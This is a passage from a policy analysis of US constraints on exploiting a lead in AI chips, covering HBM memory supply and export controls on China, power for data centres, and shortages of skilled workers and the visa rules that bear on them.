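If TSMC expanded until it could make 4 million processors a quarter, the industry would still finish only 2.9 million accelerators, because there would be no memory for the other 1.1 million processors. Building another processor fab would not raise that total, but 10% more HBM would raise it by nearly 290,000. If chip designers doubled the memory on each accelerator, the same HBM would supply only half as many.

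### Plants, contracts and allies

A government or a large buyer can secure memory in several ways, and the cheap ones are mostly the quick ones.

| Choice | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidise a stacking plant | part of a $4 billion project in Indiana | more than five years from announcement |
| Subsidise a memory fab | the investment credit, plus any grant | about eight years for Micron's New York fab |
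| Sign a long-term contract | years of purchases, even if prices fall | short, if the maker has output to allot |
| Prepay for capacity | interest on the money, and the risk of losing it | as long as the supplier takes to build |
| Rely on allied producers | the market price | none, unless a crisis stops shipments |

SK Hynix broke ground on its Indiana plant on 27 August 2026. When it announced the project in April 2024, it planned to start mass production in the second half of 2028, according to Purdue University's *SK hynix announces semiconductor advanced packaging investment in Purdue Research Park*. It now plans to finish the clean room in October 2028 and start mass production in the second half of 2029. The US government is offering up to $450 million in grants and $500 million in loans, as Kwon (2026) reports in *SK Hynix to Make HBM in America for the First Time*.

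The Indiana plant will be able to stack, package and test chips from several hundred thousand wafers a year, but the wafers will come from South Korea. The plant will give the United States its first HBM production and shorten the trip to American customers. A war or blockade that stopped shipments from Korea would still stop production in Indiana.

A subsidy can also fail to produce a plant. The European Union approved state aid for a similar facility, Intel's planned packaging plant near Wrocław, Poland, but then lost the project (Stan, 2026, *SK Hynix breaks ground on a $4B memory packaging hub in Indiana*).

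Micron is the only one of the three leading memory makers building memory fabs in the United States. In December 2025, it moved the expected start of wafer production at its first new Idaho fab from the second half of 2027 to the middle of that year, according to MarketBeat (2025). Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that new sites should add meaningfully to Micron's supply in 2028.

The New York fab is due to start production much later. Micron announced it in 2022 and poured the first concrete in July 2026. A Korean report that month, Park (2026), *Micron's New York Megafab, Four Years in Waiting*, put the first memory output in 2029. *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026), a local news report from December, puts it in 2030. If a four-year lead began now, the Idaho fab could operate for about three and a half years of it, the Indiana plant for a little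 over one year and the New York fab for less than one year.

*Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Micron raised its planned American investment to more than $250 billion through 2035 and said it aimed to make 40% of its DRAM in the country. Micron had 20.6% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter, so reaching that goal at the same share would put only about 8% of the world's DRAM production in the United States. Without a much larger programme, American buyers will depend on Korean memory well into the 2030s.

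Long-term contracts secure supply faster. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 five-year agreements running to 2030. The customers range from four of the largest cloud companies to nine small car-industry suppliers. Fortune (2026) describes the agreements as take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the customer to pay for the agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery.

Buyers who commit to fixed prices risk overpaying if the market falls. Suppose a company commits to $1 billion of memory a year for five years, and the market price halves after two. Over the last three years, it pays $1.5 billion more than a competitor buying the same amount at market prices. New plants are due to open in those years, and the memory industry has a long history of gluts. Some contracts protect buyers from rising prices instead. TrendForce says that price ceilings cover about half of all memory bought.

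A contract that only reserves existing output shifts the shortage to other buyers. Such a contract may be enough for a cloud company, but a government that cares about total supply needs the memory maker to build more capacity. Micron's contracts probably help add capacity, since they cover the first years of its new Idaho fab.

Micron has paid for a supplier's expansion. It invested $500 million in GlobalWafers, which owns the only American plant making blank 300-millimetre wafers, and signed a ten-year supply deal. James (2026) explains in *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion* that these terms met conditions GlobalWafers' chief executive had publicly set for expanding in Texas. This is unusually good evidence that a buyer's money leads to new capacity, because the supplier set its conditions first. But at a cost of capital of 8%, paying $1 billion three years before delivery costs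 the buyer about $260 million.

Relying on Samsung and SK Hynix costs nothing extra and already works. But South Korean companies earn five-sixths of the world's HBM revenue, and South Korea has a hostile neighbour and its own interests in any trade dispute. For a lead that may last four years, contracts with these companies are the sensible first step, and the case for American memory fabs depends mostly on what happens after that.

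### The controls on HBM and China's response

The HBM rule of December 2024 covers stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of chip area, and every kind of HBM then in production exceeded this threshold. The rule applies to Korean-made memory through the foreign direct product rule. Memory already packaged with a processor came under the accelerator rules instead, so Chinese companies could still buy HBM inside an H20 until April 2025.

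Chinese accelerator designers have since bought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more, according to sources in a Reuters report summarised by Popa. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

Chinese chip designers' main hope for memory at home is CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker. CSIS reported that China's share of the memory market had grown from almost nothing to 5% in five years, and by the second quarter of 2026 CXMT alone had 10% of world DRAM revenue. CXMT began trial production of HBM3E in August, sent samples to several Chinese designers and expected to start limited production by the end of December.

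Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips are usable. HardverFokusz.hu reports yields of 30% for making the chips and 70% for stacking them, or 21% overall. If those figures are right, CXMT's bigger problem is making the chips, and American rules restrict the equipment it can buy to do that. In tests, its HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3 in June 2022 and HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT is nearly three years behind if its product is counted as HBM3E, and about four and a half if it is judged by performance.

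*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping accelerators with its own brand of HBM but had not said who made the memory.

The controls have helped CXMT by giving it customers who will pay more for slower memory because they cannot buy better. The worldwide DRAM shortage may have helped more. Wang (2026) writes in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that sharply higher profits have given the company more resources to expand into HBM. American data centres are driving much of the demand, so their spending is indirectly helping to finance a Chinese competitor, and an export rule on HBM does not prevent this.

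### Did the lost market change investment?

The Chinese HBM market that the three leaders lost is small compared with their other sales. Suppose the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 each carried 128 gigabytes of foreign HBM, the amount in Huawei's 910C. At TrendForce's prices, that memory would be worth $4.6 billion to $8.4 billion a year, or about 1% of world DRAM revenue at the third-quarter rate. With free access to memory, Chinese designers might have made three times as many accelerators, but the lost sales would still be only 2% to 3% of that revenue.

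The leaders could also sell that memory, or the wafers it would have used, to someone else. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM by December 2025. The memory for Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators would be enough for about 670,000 of Nvidia's. So the argument that barred goods go to other buyers seems stronger for HBM than for the H200, though some of the capacity may have gone to ordinary DRAM, which Chinese companies can still buy.

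The export rule is a poor explanation for Micron's New York fab or SK Hynix's Indiana plant, because Micron announced its project more than two years before BIS restricted HBM, and SK Hynix announced its own eight months before. Micron gave AI demand as the reason for its larger American programme, and Cai and Yang of Reuters report the same purpose for SK Hynix's plant. Investment rose after the controls. Micron raised its planned spending for its 2026 financial year from about $20 billion to about $27 billion.

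SK Hynix is very unlikely to be short of money for research at its current profits, but a glut could change that. If prices collapse around 2028 and the leading memory makers postpone HBM plants while CXMT's lines stay full of Chinese orders, the loss of the Chinese market will have begun to affect their investment.

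## Supplying power to data centres

Even with all the memory it needs, an accelerator does nothing until it has electricity. Suppose Washington withheld the roughly 850,000 H200s that its January 2026 rule lets China buy, and American companies took them instead. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, together they need

850,000 × 1.4 kW = 1,190,000 kW

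or about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $21 billion. If they are worth running for five years, every year they wait for power wastes more than $4 billion.

Companies try to avoid storing chips they cannot yet power by ordering them to arrive when a building is ready, so a power shortage usually leads to fewer orders. A shortage also favours newer chips, because an operator with a fixed supply of electricity does best to use it for the chips that do the most work per watt, and those are usually the newest. An H200 that China cannot buy may therefore have no American buyer, even when newer chips are scarce.

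### Connecting a large site

A developer first applies to the local utility or the regional grid operator for a connection, stating how much power the site will draw and when it will start. Many developers apply in several places for one project, because an application costs little compared with a year's delay. The connection queues therefore include sites that nobody will build.

Engineers then carry out a grid study, modelling the network with the new site at full load, on the hottest and coldest days and with a major line or power station out of action. If something would overload, they work out what to strengthen and what it will cost. When one applicant withdraws, the results can change for everyone behind it in the queue. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey, proposed in November 2026 to study large customers and new power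 plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

The upgrades may only require thicker wires on existing towers, or they may require a new line across many people's land, which takes longer. The utility and the developer also have to order equipment, especially transformers, which lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to one a building can use. Large transformers take an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and the largest, which connect power plants to the grid, take 144, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Crews then install and test the equipment, and the utility turns on the site's power, often in stages.

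There is no standard wait for a connection of 1.2 gigawatts, but a one-year study followed by a 128-week wait for transformers would take about three and a half years. By then, the H200s would have lost 70% of their useful life, and a four-year lead in chips would be nearly over. Ordering the transformers on the first day would cut the wait to two and a half years, at the risk of buying the wrong ones. Both figures are rough minimums and exclude a new power line, which a site this large is likely to need.

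A company could avoid some of these problems by splitting the chips among a dozen sites of 100 megawatts, each small enough to use spare capacity on the local grid. That would suit chips that run finished models for customers, but it would be much worse for training a single large model, because the chips training it have to exchange data constantly.

A data-centre building takes only about two years to construct, so the opening date often depends on when power is available. Developers have responded by ordering equipment before they have a customer, though only companies that can afford the loss if no customer signs up can do this. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron, the oil company, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed a 20-year deal to supply Microsoft with power from them.

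### How much power data centres may need

Forecasts of American demand have grown so quickly that they are hard to plan around. In April 2025 the energy-research firm BNEF expected data centres to need about 78 gigawatts in 2035, but it raised this to 106 gigawatts that December and to 194 in July 2026, about a fifth of US power use (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Another BNEF model, based on expected chip supply, forecasts 118 gigawatts by 2030 and 207 by 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). Its figure for 2033 is higher than the firm's other forecast for 2035.

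*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives a lower estimate than BNEF's. It projects that data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 74 gigawatts, with a range of 59 to 96. Part of the gap may arise because BNEF's figure reflects the highest demand a grid has to be ready for, while most sites average less. The two central estimates for 2030 would agree if data centres drew 63% of BNEF's figure on average.

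Forecasts based on shipments of chips and servers avoid counting the duplicate applications in utilities' queues, but they assume that operators will find power for everything they buy. If operators can't, the forecast demand will never reach the grid, and chipmakers will lose orders.

The national totals also don't show where the shortage is. According to Howland's *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (2026), the consulting firm ICF thinks PJM and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, have no spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. Its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for reliable supply, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026). One 1.2-gigawatt site for H200s would widen that gap by about a sixth.

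### Shortages of turbines and transformers

By mid-2026, the three main makers of large gas turbines had worldwide orders and reservations for 220 gigawatts: 116 for GE Vernova, 69 for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi (Jaffe, 2026). GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts in the quarter to June and signed contracts for 20. At that rate of shipping, it would need almost ten years to deliver all 116 gigawatts.

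GE Vernova nevertheless expects to build turbines much faster. It is taking reservations for delivery in 2031, as Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, so it must plan to nearly double its output. Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy has waits of three years or more and thinks demand could stay high through 2035. If AI demand falls, some reservations may not become orders, which would shorten the queue for other buyers.

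The transformer shortage may get worse before new factories help. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites figures showing that demand for the type that connects power plants to the grid rose 274% between 2019 and 2025. Dunlop is an industry executive with an interest in more grid spending, but researchers at Johns Hopkins University reach a similar conclusion. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that they expect supply to fall behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, and a disruption to trade would raise the shortfall to 25%, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026).

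The United States imports about 80% of its large transformers, mainly from countries such as Mexico and South Korea. Zhao Ying, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, also points out that Cleveland-Cliffs is the only company that makes the special steel for their cores in the United States. A tariff on transformers or steel could therefore delay the data centres that a tariff on chips is supposed to serve.

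Transformer factories look like a good use of a temporary lead. Companies are investing nearly $2 billion in North American capacity, about a tenth of the cost of one advanced fab, and expect the new lines to open around 2028. The factories cost little compared with the chips that would sit idle without transformers, and the rest of the grid needs transformers even if the AI boom ends.

### New power plants in the United States and China

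American developers added 53 gigawatts of large power plants in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned 86 gigawatts for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Those totals are a poor measure of how many chips the plants can run, because solar panels produce nothing at night and batteries only store what other plants make. The table converts the 2026 plan to average output, and its percentages are rough assumptions.

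| Planned for 2026 | Capacity (gigawatts) | Assumed average use | Average output (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 25% | 10.9 |
| Battery storage | 24 | none | 0 |
| Wind | 11.8 | 35% | 4.1 |
| Gas | 6.3 | 60% | 3.8 |
| All four | about 86 | | about 19 |

Nvidia's expected output for 2026 equals about 9 million B300 chips. Assuming each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, they would need about 18 gigawatts in total. If half of them go to American data centres, those chips alone would use nearly half the average output of the new power plants. The country could probably manage that for a year or two, but chip output is doubling every year, faster than power-plant construction is growing.

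China's power capacity is growing much faster than America's. It reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to national figures reported by Xinhua (2026). That means China added about 410 gigawatts in twelve months, nearly five times what American developers planned to add in 2026. Solar and wind made up about three-quarters of the increase.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States, since only China's figure includes rooftop panels. China also gets less electricity from each new gigawatt than it used to. Its plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, or about a third of the time (National Business Daily, 2026). That was 214 hours fewer than a year before, so output grew much more slowly than capacity.

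Electricity is unlikely to limit Chinese AI. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. If Huawei's chips used twice as much power as Nvidia's for the same work, they would need about 2.5 gigawatts. China adds that much generating capacity in a week or two, even after adjusting for the low average output of its solar and wind plants. It can therefore use inefficient chips if it can get enough of them. The American controls restrict chips, which China lacks, but the United States is increasingly short of electricity.

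### Six ways to power the same chips

The table compares ways of supplying 1.2 gigawatts. The costs are based on assumed prices of $2,500 a kilowatt for gas and $250 a kilowatt-hour for batteries, and on the most recent American plant for nuclear.

| Option | Speed | Cost | Who pays | Local opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | about three and a half years, longer with a new line | depends on the lines needed | all customers, unless special rates apply | often strong along new lines |
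| On-site gas | three to five years for large turbines | $3 billion plus fuel | the developer | air pollution and noise |
| Batteries | one to two years | $1.2 billion for four hours | the developer or utility | usually modest, mostly about fires |
| Nuclear | about three years for a restart, ten or more for a new plant | $19 billion if new | the buyer, or utility customers | varies widely, often lower near existing plants |
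| Flexible demand | as soon as the utility agrees | a little lost computing | the developer | little, though backup generators are noisy |
| Building abroad | depends on the host | similar, plus security | often foreign investors | falls on the host country |

Grid upgrades serve other customers too, which makes it hard to decide who should pay. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion to connect a data centre and plans to recover the money evenly over 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the utility still has $750 million to collect from everyone else. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* notes that states have begun to require special rates for large customers. Such rates can oblige a data centre to keep paying for a minimum number of years.

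Households have some reason to be suspicious. They paid an average of 18.19 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first eight months of 2026, nearly 7% more than a year before. Dunlop blames the increase on the shortage of grid equipment, although fuel prices and storm repairs also affect bills. Yury Dvorkin, the Johns Hopkins study's lead author, told Trapnell that utilities have to outbid data-centre developers for transformers and pass the cost on to customers. Higher bills can turn people across a state against data centres, even if they live nowhere near one.

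On-site gas lets a developer avoid much of the wait for a grid connection, but the developer must then wait for turbines. A site that runs entirely on its own power also needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance. It might need six 300-megawatt turbines to guarantee the output of four. Small portable turbines arrive sooner but burn more fuel for the same power. Elon Musk's company xAI used them to open its Memphis data centre quickly, and residents and civil-rights groups fought the project over air pollution.

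Batteries can power a site through the hours when the grid is short of electricity, but they don't generate any themselves. Solar panels and batteries together could in theory supply the whole site, and developers are building more solar plants with batteries, according to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026). But if the panels averaged a quarter of their capacity, the site would need 4.8 gigawatts of them, nearly six times the capacity of the largest solar project due to open in the United States in 2026.

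Nuclear power is steady and needs little land, but a new plant would open long after a four-year lead had ended. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts and opened seven years late. Restarting a closed reactor is much quicker, but few are in good enough condition. Constellation announced in 2024 that it would reopen one at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft, and later set a target of 2027. A company can also buy the output of a running reactor almost at once, though other customers then have to get their power elsewhere.

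Flexible demand looks like the best value. Grids run short of power in only a small part of the year, so a site that agrees to cut its use in those hours may not have to wait for every upgrade. If the grid is short for 50 hours a year, the site loses 0.6% of its annual computing, worth about $24 million on the H200s in the example, while waiting another year for a full connection costs more than $4 billion. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, expects flexible customers to get power first. Federal regulators have already approved this kind of service on the grid that covers much of the central plains.

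The gain shrinks as more sites join, because later sites would add to the shortage. The first few gigawatts of flexible demand may have to switch off for 50 hours a year, but later sites might have to switch off for several hundred. Some operators also can't interrupt service to their customers, though they may be able to move the work to another region or run on batteries.

Building abroad avoids American queues. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that close allies can help the United States overcome its energy and permitting problems. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would use five gigawatts, four times as much as the H200s. But the host controls the electricity, so chips there add less to durable capability than chips at home.

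### Federal policy

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and for the power equipment that serves them. In October his energy secretary told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates long-distance transmission, to consider national rules for connecting large customers.

On 18 June 2026, FERC found that the major grid operators' rules appeared inadequate for data centres and told the operators to respond (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The Department of Energy (2026) applauded the orders, although they stopped short of what the administration had asked for (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). FERC's David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find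 their own.

PJM had proposed to cut power in a shortage to large customers that had not brought matching new power plants. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November, sixteen months after Trump's permitting order. A customer applying at the end of 2026 still faces mostly the old rules, partly because states regulate retail electricity and a federal agency can't simply put data centres at the front of the queue.

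The administration's tax policy works in the opposite direction. Under the July 2025 law that raised the chip credit, solar and wind projects that start construction after 4 July 2026 can claim the main clean-power credits only if they are running by the end of 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that investment in clean-energy manufacturing was 34% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But most of the cancelled investment was in batteries and electric vehicles, and some carmakers have since switched to making batteries for the grid.

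So far the damage to power supply seems limited. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, found that developers cancelled 4.7% of the clean power they had planned at the start of 2025 (13.1 of 281.7 gigawatts) and 2.9% of planned fossil-fuel capacity. But developers may be rushing some of 2026's record construction to beat the deadline, which would leave fewer projects to follow. New gas plants could not easily fill that gap before 2030 because of the wait for turbines. A government that wanted to use a four-year lead would probably do the opposite and subsidise whatever can open soonest.

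### AI demand or export rules?

Data-centre plans grew faster after Washington relaxed its export rules than after it tightened them, which is nearly the reverse of what one would expect if the restrictions were driving investment. BNEF raised its 2035 forecast by 36% between April and December 2025, a period that began with the ban on the H20, and by another 83% by July 2026, after Washington had opened the way for H200 sales to China.

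Turbine orders followed a similar path. According to GE Vernova (2025), the company's gas orders and reservations grew from 55 to 62 gigawatts in the quarter to September 2025. They then grew by an average of 18 gigawatts a quarter, reaching 116 gigawatts by June 2026. These orders come from all kinds of customers worldwide, so they are only indirect evidence about American data centres. But Utility Dive reports that large data-centre operators ordered $900 million of the company's grid equipment in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $600 million in all of 2024. ServerNews' *GE Vernova's Order Book Reaches $197 Billion* (2026) names data centres as the main reason the company's total orders nearly doubled in a year.

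The timing is a poor test, because so few H200s reached China that American buyers had little reason to build less. The quantities are more convincing. BNEF's last revision added 88 gigawatts to its forecast. All the H200s under the cap would need 1.2 gigawatts, and the chips that SemiAnalysis thinks smugglers took to China would need about 1.5 gigawatts more. Even if all these chips went to American data centres, they would account for only 3% of the increase.

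AI demand therefore explains data-centre investment far better than the export rules do. But a shortage of power for data centres could influence the rules. If American operators can't power the chips they want, Nvidia will have a stronger case for selling them abroad, and officials who promised that withheld chips would help American buyers will find it harder to refuse. A sign of this would be exporters citing the shortage of American power in their licence applications.

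## Training and attracting skilled workers

A student who starts an engineering degree now will probably contribute little to a chip factory until about 2032, after a four-year lead has ended. An engineer who already works for TSMC in Taiwan can contribute within weeks of arriving in Phoenix. A country that wants to use a temporary lead therefore depends mostly on people who already have the skills, or nearly have them.

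| Worker | Time to train | Years of work within a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Technician, short course | ten days to twelve weeks, then training at the fab | more than three |
| Technician, apprenticeship | 18 to 24 months | two to two and a half |
| Engineering graduate new to chips | one to two years | two to three |
| New engineering student | five to six years | none |
| Electrician | four to five years | none |
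| AI researcher starting a doctorate | about five years | none |
| Export enforcement officer with relevant experience | several months | more than three |

The engineering rows use a BIS survey of chip companies, which *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) cites for the one to two years of extra training. The last three rows are rough assumptions. The table also understates the value of apprentices, who do useful work while they learn.

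### How many workers are missing?

The most recent estimate comes from a July 2026 study by the consulting firm McKinsey, published with the foundation of the industry association SEMI. Quinn's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* reports that the U.S. chip industry will need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030: 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. McKinsey expects only about 62,000 to be available, which leaves a shortage of 127,000.

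News reports tend to use the top of McKinsey's range. *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms* (Yu, 2026), for example, cites a shortage of "as many as 157,000" workers. That is 30,000 more than the bottom of the range, and McKinsey expects almost exactly that many workers from training programmes funded by the CHIPS Act. So the higher figure seems to assume that those programmes produce hardly anyone. McKinsey built an earlier range the same way in *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap*, which put the 2029 shortage at 59,000 if the programmes met their targets and 146,000 if they fell short.

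McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) shows how the firm made that earlier forecast. The firm estimated demand from new fabs by multiplying the capacity that companies had announced by the number of workers usually needed per unit of capacity. For supply, it assumed that the share of engineering graduates taking chip jobs would stay at 3%.

Both assumptions can make the shortage look too large. Companies often open fabs late, as Intel is doing in Ohio. Manufacturing accounts for 140,000 jobs, or about 74% of the demand in the 2026 study. If a third of those jobs came after 2030, demand would fall by 47,000 and the shortage would shrink from 127,000 to 80,000. Companies can also raise pay to attract more engineers. If 200,000 engineers graduate each year, increasing the share who join the industry from 3% to 6% would raise the number of recruits over five years from 30,000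 to 60,000. Greater automation could also reduce the number of workers each fab needs.

Other forecasts are lower. *Chipping Away* (2023), by the chip industry's trade association (SIA) and Oxford Economics, compared expected job openings with the number of students finishing relevant courses. It predicted that companies would fail to fill 67,000 of about 115,000 new jobs by 2030. Karsten and Koslosky cite a BIS estimate of only 70,000 new jobs by 2032. Some reports quote total openings, which include replacements for workers who retire or leave. For example, the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives 134,300 total openings for technicians, far more than the number of new technician jobs.

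The US chip industry has been losing jobs, so it does not yet have a general shortage of workers. Amtec's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), a staffing firm's summary of official data, shows that employment in chips and other electronic components fell 8%, from about 401,000 at its 2023 peak to 368,400 in March 2026. That category includes companies that make no chips. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026) estimate that the Act created 15,000 to 16,000 direct chip jobs. If so, the fall would have been larger without it.

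The evidence for a shortage of engineers is more convincing. In McKinsey's survey, 73% of employers had significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48% for technicians. At a 2025 workshop held by Karsten and Koslosky's research centre, industry representatives were also more worried about a shortage of people with advanced degrees than of technicians. SEMI's foundation runs a federally funded training network, so SEMI has an interest in these findings, but that would give it more reason to exaggerate the shortage of technicians, whom the network can train quickly.

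### Electricians, AI researchers and enforcement staff

McKinsey's total leaves out the people who build the fabs. Karsten and Koslosky write that projects in Arizona and Ohio reportedly ran late for lack of electricians and pipefitters with clean-room experience. TSMC's account of its first Arizona fab is broadly consistent with this, but Intel blamed weak demand for the delay in Ohio. Data centres and power projects need electricians too, so the AI boom that pays for new fabs can also slow their construction. Karsten and Koslosky also worry that the specialised crews may scatter when the boom ends, leaving the next fab with the same shortage.

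The computer scientists counted in McKinsey's forecast work for chip companies, so the forecast is little help in estimating the supply of AI researchers. Vacancies would also be a poor measure, because a laboratory short of top researchers usually fills them by raising its offers or hiring from a competitor. A move between two American laboratories does not increase the national total. To increase that total, a country has to train more researchers, which takes too long, or attract them from abroad.

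Enforcement staff are the cheapest group to expand. The number of extra officers BIS needs depends on how many shipments and foreign data centres it wants to inspect. But if each officer costs $250,000 a year, including support staff and travel, 200 more would cost $50 million a year. The government could have collected up to 12 times that in duty on Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a single quarter. Unlike a new fab, more officers could also prolong the US lead.

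### How TSMC staffed its Arizona fabs

According to GPEC, Phoenix's economic development council, TSMC hired its first large group of employees for Arizona from across the United States in April 2021 (*TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*, 2021). Two years later, when machine installation fell behind, TSMC decided to bring in around 500 workers from Taiwan.

The building unions objected. In the Taipei Times (2023), union leader Aaron Butler argued that Arizona workers had been building fabs for Intel for 40 years, and that TSMC was blaming them for its delays so that it could bring in cheaper foreign labour. TSMC replied that it needed a limited number of people with specific skills for a limited time. Both could have been right about skills, since Arizona had plenty of people who could build a fab but few who had installed TSMC's own production lines.

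Taiwanese staff also helped run the finished fab. TSMC had hired 2,200 of a planned 4,500 employees, about half of them from Taiwan, according to Financial Times figures cited by 9to5Mac. About half the staff were still from Taiwan when production began at the end of 2024, according to a New York Times report that 9to5Mac cited later. So roughly 1,100 people from Taiwan helped start the first fab. Its share of working chips soon matched that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

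TSMC has since said in an article for AZ Big Media that it employs more than 3,000 people in Arizona. Pearl Chang Esau, a workforce consultant for the company, told Yu that the campus should create 25,000 jobs over the next decade or so, half of them for locally hired technicians. EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) gives a projection of more than 21,000. To reach 25,000 in ten years, TSMC would have to add about 2,200 people a year, roughly three times its average so far.

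TSMC's apprenticeship program is still small. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expands apprenticeship program in Phoenix, Arizona* reports that the company first planned to train 80 technicians over five years, then raised the target to 130 by 2025, in addition to eight it had already taken on. It was investing more than $5 million, or at least $36,000 per apprentice. At that rate, training 2,000 would cost $72 million, while leaving a finished $20 billion fab idle costs about $133 million a month. A company that expects a shortage should therefore train too many technicians rather than too few.

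Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reports that most of the engineers TSMC recruits in the United States come from Arizona State University. TSMC's summer internships grew from 16 in 2023 to nearly 200 in 2025, but even if every intern joined the company, they would fill less than a tenth of the jobs it needs to add each year.

Short courses can train people before the jobs exist. More than 900 people completed a ten-day course that Maricopa County's community colleges designed with Intel and TSMC. Many of the graduates who answered a survey were still looking for work, because employers had slowed their hiring. TechEd Magazine reports that similar courses place 70% to 90% of their students when employers tie the courses to vacancies. But a college can't match a course to vacancies if the fab opens a year late.

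Bringing in experienced staff from Taiwan is the best way to open a fab quickly, because they have practical knowledge that no American college can teach. But their move leaves fewer experienced people in Taiwan, and they may go home. TSMC says they are there to train Americans. The second fab, due to start production in 2027, will be a good test of that training. If it can open with a much smaller share of Taiwanese staff, the United States will have gained skills that could outlast the lead, but if it needs another thousand people from Taiwan, the country will still depend on them for most of those skills.

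### Visas

Immigration can add engineers almost as quickly as company transfers, and many of the people are already in the country. International students earn about six in ten American master's degrees and doctorates in chip-related fields. McKinsey expects 35% to 40% of graduates at that level to leave after their studies. Of every 1,000 graduates, about 375 would leave and 625 would stay, so persuading half of those leaving to stay would raise the supply by 30% without training more people.

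These graduates can work for up to 36 months on a student visa if they have science or engineering degrees, which lets them contribute for three-quarters of a four-year lead. After that, most need another visa, and many apply for the H-1B, a work visa for skilled employees. The government issues only 85,000 new H-1Bs a year for all industries and chooses among applications by lottery. H-1B holders can apply for permanent residence, but applicants from India and China can wait decades for it.

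The government has recently made the H-1B more expensive and changed the lottery to favour higher salaries. Spread over the six years an H-1B can last, the $100,000 fee on new visas adds only about 8% to the cost of an engineer who costs a chip company $200,000 a year. But the company can't know how long the engineer will stay, and if he or she leaves after two years, the fee adds 25%. A start-up would find that risk much harder to take than Nvidia would.

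The lottery change hurts new graduates most, since they earn less than experienced engineers. Both changes probably affect TSMC's transfers from Taiwan less, because companies can move their own staff on other kinds of visa. Karsten and Koslosky say only that the two changes may limit applications, and the evidence supports little more than that. It would be stronger if it showed chip companies hiring fewer foreign graduates than before but as many American ones.

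### Natcast and the CHIPS research money

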